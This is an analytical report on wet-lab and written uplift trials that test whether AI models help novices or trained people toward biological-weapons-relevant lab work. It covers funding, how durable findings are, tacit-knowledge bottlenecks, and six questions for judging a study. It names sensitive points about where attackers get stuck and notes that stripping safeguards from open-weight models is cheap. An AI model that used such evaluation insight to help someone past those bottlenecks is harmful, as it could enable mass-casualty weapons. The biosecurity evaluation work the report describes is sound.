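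Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models, but gives no dates or numbers. Anthropic has repeated its on-paper trials more often than anyone else, though with changes each time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one Anthropic laboratory trial, which had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. Some of the staff whom Righetti considers scarce are employed by contractors. Signature Science (2026), whose experts OpenAI used to test o1, advertises that it designs laboratory uplift tests, so it could be hired to repeat trials.

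In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly in computing, model credits and access to their models. According to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*, the lab will be an independent non-profit and start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times describes the lab's second aim as making sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Uplift trials could fit under that aim, but neither account mentions them, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge.

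The AI Security Institute is more likely to run repeated trials. It has already run laboratory studies with novices, and Eastern Eye reports that the same package gives it another £120 million (about $160 million) for testing and research. That is more than 80 times the cost of Active Site's trial, but the institute has to spread the money over every kind of AI risk, and it has not said how much will go to trials with people.

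## Which findings last as models improve

Until someone runs a series of comparable trials, readers have to judge which existing findings still hold. Even within one study, some findings last longer than others, because only some depend on the model tested.

| Kind of finding | Example | What makes it go out of date | Rough lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model did not help | No gain on the core laboratory tasks in 2025 | A stronger model, better tools, more practised users | Months |
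| A model did help | Novices did better on written biology questions | For the direction, very little; for the size, almost anything | Years for the direction, months for the size |
| How well people do without AI | 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks | Better teaching material, AI answers in search engines | A few years |
| Where people get stuck | Choosing DNA pieces, laboratory work | Better advice for some steps, practice or robots for others | Months to many years |
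| How users handle AI | 40% never uploaded an image | Experience, new interfaces | A year or two |
| Which research methods work | Notebooks show people's choices better than their requests for materials do | Changes in how people work | Usually many years |

The lifespans are judgements based on the cases in the earlier sections, since nobody has measured them.

The 6.6% success rate without AI is probably the most underrated finding. Righetti, in his post for METR (2026), counts it as one of two main reasons the laboratory trial was informative, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do. Active Site's firewalls kept AI out of the comparison group, so this rate should change only as fast as beginners and online tutorials do.

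Even a good study method can stop working. In a study of software developers, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so METR's estimate of the benefit was probably too low. A biology trial could have the same problem if keen AI users refuse to spend eight weeks in the internet-only group.

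### Why help should last and null results should not

In a comment under a SecureBio post, a reader argues that findings that AI helps with biological weapons last. If one model gives uplift and models only become more capable, its successor presumably gives uplift too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards hold. A null result can go out of date, because the next model may give uplift even though the tested one did not.

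By the same logic, a null result also applies to earlier, weaker models. If the models of mid-2025 gave novices little help in the laboratory, those of 2024 probably didn't help them much either. Brent and McKelvey claim that three models from 2024 were "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. Active Site's novices had stronger models and still did no better than the internet-only group. This is only modest evidence against the claim, because the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate, and paid volunteers may be less determined than the users Brent and McKelvey had in mind.

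The argument that help lasts depends on four premises:

- The original gain was real.
- The later model is at least as good at the task.
- People can use the later model as freely and as well as the old one.
- The comparison group stays the same.

The first premise may be false for small trials. Active Site's trial needed 13 successes for a significant result, which would have meant an uplift ratio of about 2.6. If the true ratio had been 2, any significant result would have overstated it. A small trial can therefore be right that AI helps but overstate the size of the effect, even when the finding is first published.

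The second premise usually holds over a whole model generation but not for every release. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using Opus 4.5, although they had one less day to work.

A company can train its next model to refuse questions that the old one answered. A finding that the old model helped would then no longer describe the company's product, but it would still describe what models of that ability can do. How much the refusals matter depends on what other models people can use. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra says her team found that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, were quite comparable in capability to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap. So if an open-weight model is as capable as the one in the trial, the finding still applies even if commercial chatbots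 refuse more questions.

Companies retire old models, usually after releasing better ones. Researchers then can't repeat a trial with the same model, which makes its finding harder to check but not false. Other findings come from models with restricted access. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview helped biologists, but the public couldn't use the model then, so the finding was weak evidence of what the public could do at the time.

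A new trial might find no uplift simply because its comparison group can use search engines that now give AI answers. That wouldn't contradict an earlier finding of uplift, because a trial whose comparison group has an AI-free web measures what AI adds altogether, while one whose comparison group has today's web measures what one more model adds to the AI people already have. Someone asking whether dangerous work has become easier since 2022 needs the first measurement, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the second. Paskov and colleagues separate a trial's own comparison group from the reference point used to compare results over time, and a study that states both can be useful to both readers.

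The success rate with AI holds up better over time than its ratio to the success rate with only the internet, because that ratio can fall as the internet-only rate rises. Suppose 40% of people succeed with a model and 10% with only the internet, a ratio of 4. Two years later, 45% succeed with a newer model and 25% with only the internet, a ratio of 1.8. A developer that had set its limit at a ratio of 2 would reject the first model and accept the newer one, although more people succeed with the newer one.

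When a trial finds that a model helped, the lasting conclusion is fairly narrow. It is that people like the participants can do at least about as well with a model at least as capable, provided that some such model will answer them. A null result supports less than that about the next model.

### Whether human bottlenecks are permanent

A null result would last much longer if the obstacle were the person's lack of laboratory skill rather than the limits of the model. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, a written procedure never quite fits another laboratory because the water, equipment, materials and local expertise all differ, so someone has to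 adapt it.

These bottlenecks are permanent only if novices fail because of their own limits rather than bad advice, better advice cannot make up for their missing skill, and novices will always have to do the work themselves.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues undermines the first of these conditions for DNA assembly, where many failures began with a wrong choice at the computer. Whether the second holds depends on the kind of skill. Jia and colleagues describe three kinds of tacit knowledge identified in earlier research. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand. "Communal" knowledge is spread across people who work together. A model could supply much of the weak kind, but a novice can only get the somatic kind by practising.

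Adapting a procedure to local conditions looks mostly like weak tacit knowledge. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests models on this with 149 tasks, drawn from changes that scientists made during real experiments. In each task, a model must change a published laboratory procedure and track how the change affects later steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. With repeated attempts, the models recovered between a fifth and two-fifths of the marks they had missed, though a novice might not know which attempt to trust.

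These scores support the Georgetown article's point that adaptation is hard, but they also show that part of the difficulty comes from the models' limits, which may not last. Another part comes from the user and is likely to remain. A model can adjust for unusual water or an old machine only if someone mentions it, and a beginner may not notice that it matters.

The third condition is the easiest to get around, because a remote laboratory could do the physical work for the novice.

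#### Evidence that separates the model from the hands

A wet-lab trial measures both the model and the people using it, while a test of the model alone shows only the model's limits. If a model fails a written task despite good elicitation, greater skill at the bench won't correct its advice. If the model succeeds but its users fail, they may have asked badly, distrusted a good answer or made a mistake at the bench. Transcripts and lab notebooks help to tell these apart, as they did for the DNA pieces.

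A trial could separate them more cleanly by varying both the advice and the hands. The success rates below are invented.

| Who does the work | Advice from the model | Advice from an expert on a video call |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 15% | 40% |
| Trained technicians | 50% | 90% |

Novices succeed 15% of the time with the model's advice and 40% with an expert's, so the model's weaker advice accounts for 25 points of their failure rate. Technicians with the same expert succeed 90% of the time, and that 50-point gap comes from the novices' lack of skill. A new model as good as the expert could bring novices to about 40%, but not to 90%. The technicians' results with the model are harder to interpret, because technicians would probably notice and correct some of its mistakes.

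Nobody has published such a trial. The closest figure is the 41% success rate among the 29 people in the laboratory trial who had a workable plan, and they weren't a random group.

Coaching by an expert over a video call is a better test than written instructions because future models may be able to watch people work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that vision, video and voice will probably be essential to an AI "lab assistant" for people with few skills, although the version its volunteers tried worked badly. If an expert can teach beginners most of what they need over video, a model could in principle do the same. If even the expert can't, the null result in novices should last for some time.

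### Whether people with some training benefit first

Almost all the laboratory evidence concerns novices, and some people who work on biosecurity think this is the wrong group to watch. Someone who can already do most of the work may need help with only one or two steps, and a model could provide that help long before it could guide a beginner through the whole process. By the time a trial finds that novices benefit, models may have been helping partly trained people for years, so waiting for null results in novices to change would be a mistake.

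SecureBio guesses in its post that the first offenders would be people who were "almost capable" without AI. Past attackers often had training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior army researcher. The outside experts who tried ChatGPT agent also expected it to help graduate students and researchers more than beginners.

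But nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial large enough to measure uplift in people with some training, so the order remains an assumption. Righetti explains that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define for novel research and that dangerous work needs more oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. Researchers could reduce that problem by comparing each expert with themselves in a *crossover* design, in which each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half start with AI.

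The benefit also depends on how much training people have. Someone who can already complete every step has nothing to gain, so people with moderate training, such as recent biology graduates, may benefit most.

The main reply is that novices are far more numerous. American universities awarded 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, which at a constant rate would make about 2.6 million over 20 years. The country has roughly 260 million other adults, or 100 times as many. Suppose one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass harm, and that AI makes each of them ten times more likely to succeed:

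| | Would-be attackers | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Extra expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduates | 2.6 | 1% | 10% | 0.23 |
| Everyone else | 260 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.23 |

All of these inputs are invented except the rough population sizes, and willingness to do harm may differ between the groups. With these inputs, a gain of nine percentage points among graduates adds as much risk as a gain of 0.09 points among everyone else.

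The two positions are compatible, because one is about who benefits earliest and the other about who eventually adds the most risk. Under either one, a null result in novices isn't very reassuring. If trained people benefit first, the trial tested the wrong group. If the number of people matters most, even a tiny gain among novices is worrying, and no trial could detect it. Active Site's confidence interval included a gain of 6.9 points, more than 70 times the 0.09 in the table. The trial's tasks were also only part of what an attack would require, so its success rates can't be used as the chances in the table.

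### Six questions to ask of a new study

Published reports often leave out details readers need to judge the results. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that system cards may not even say whether participants had a day or a week. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers only preliminary guidance on reporting uplift studies. When a report omits such details, that is a reason to trust its result less.

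1. Which model did people use? Look for a name and a dated version. If the researchers withheld the name, as RAND did in 2024, nobody can tell whether today's models are stronger. If participants could choose among several models, the result describes the mixture.

2. How old was the model? Count from its release, not from the paper's date, and check whether a clearly stronger model is now available. If there is one, a null result is mostly history. A finding of help probably still holds, but the safeguards may have changed.

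3. What did the researchers switch off? They may have removed safety filters, web browsing or the AI answers in the comparison group's search engine. A trial with the filters on can underestimate what a model is able to do, and one with the filters off can overestimate what the public can get from it.

4. Who took part, and what did they try to do? Check that the participants resemble the people you are worried about. One of the interviewees also warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule out the routes nobody studied.

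5. What size of effect could the study have seen? For success rates, divide 200 by the square root of the number of people per group. The answer is roughly the gain, in percentage points, that the study would usually detect if about half of the participants succeed. With 25 people per group it is 40 points, and with 100 it is 20. When few people succeed, as in Active Site's trial, the detectable gain is smaller in points but larger as a ratio. If a smaller gain would worry you, the right reading of a null result may be, in SecureBio's words, "this design can't see the risk."

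6. What would overturn the result? If people failed because a model gave them wrong answers, a newer model that answers the same questions correctly is good reason to doubt the null result. If they failed at the bench with correct instructions, better answers to those questions would change little, and only a new trial could show that a model had helped them past the practical difficulty. A finding of help would be in doubt if a larger trial of the same model found no gain, or if every available model of similar ability reliably refused to answer.
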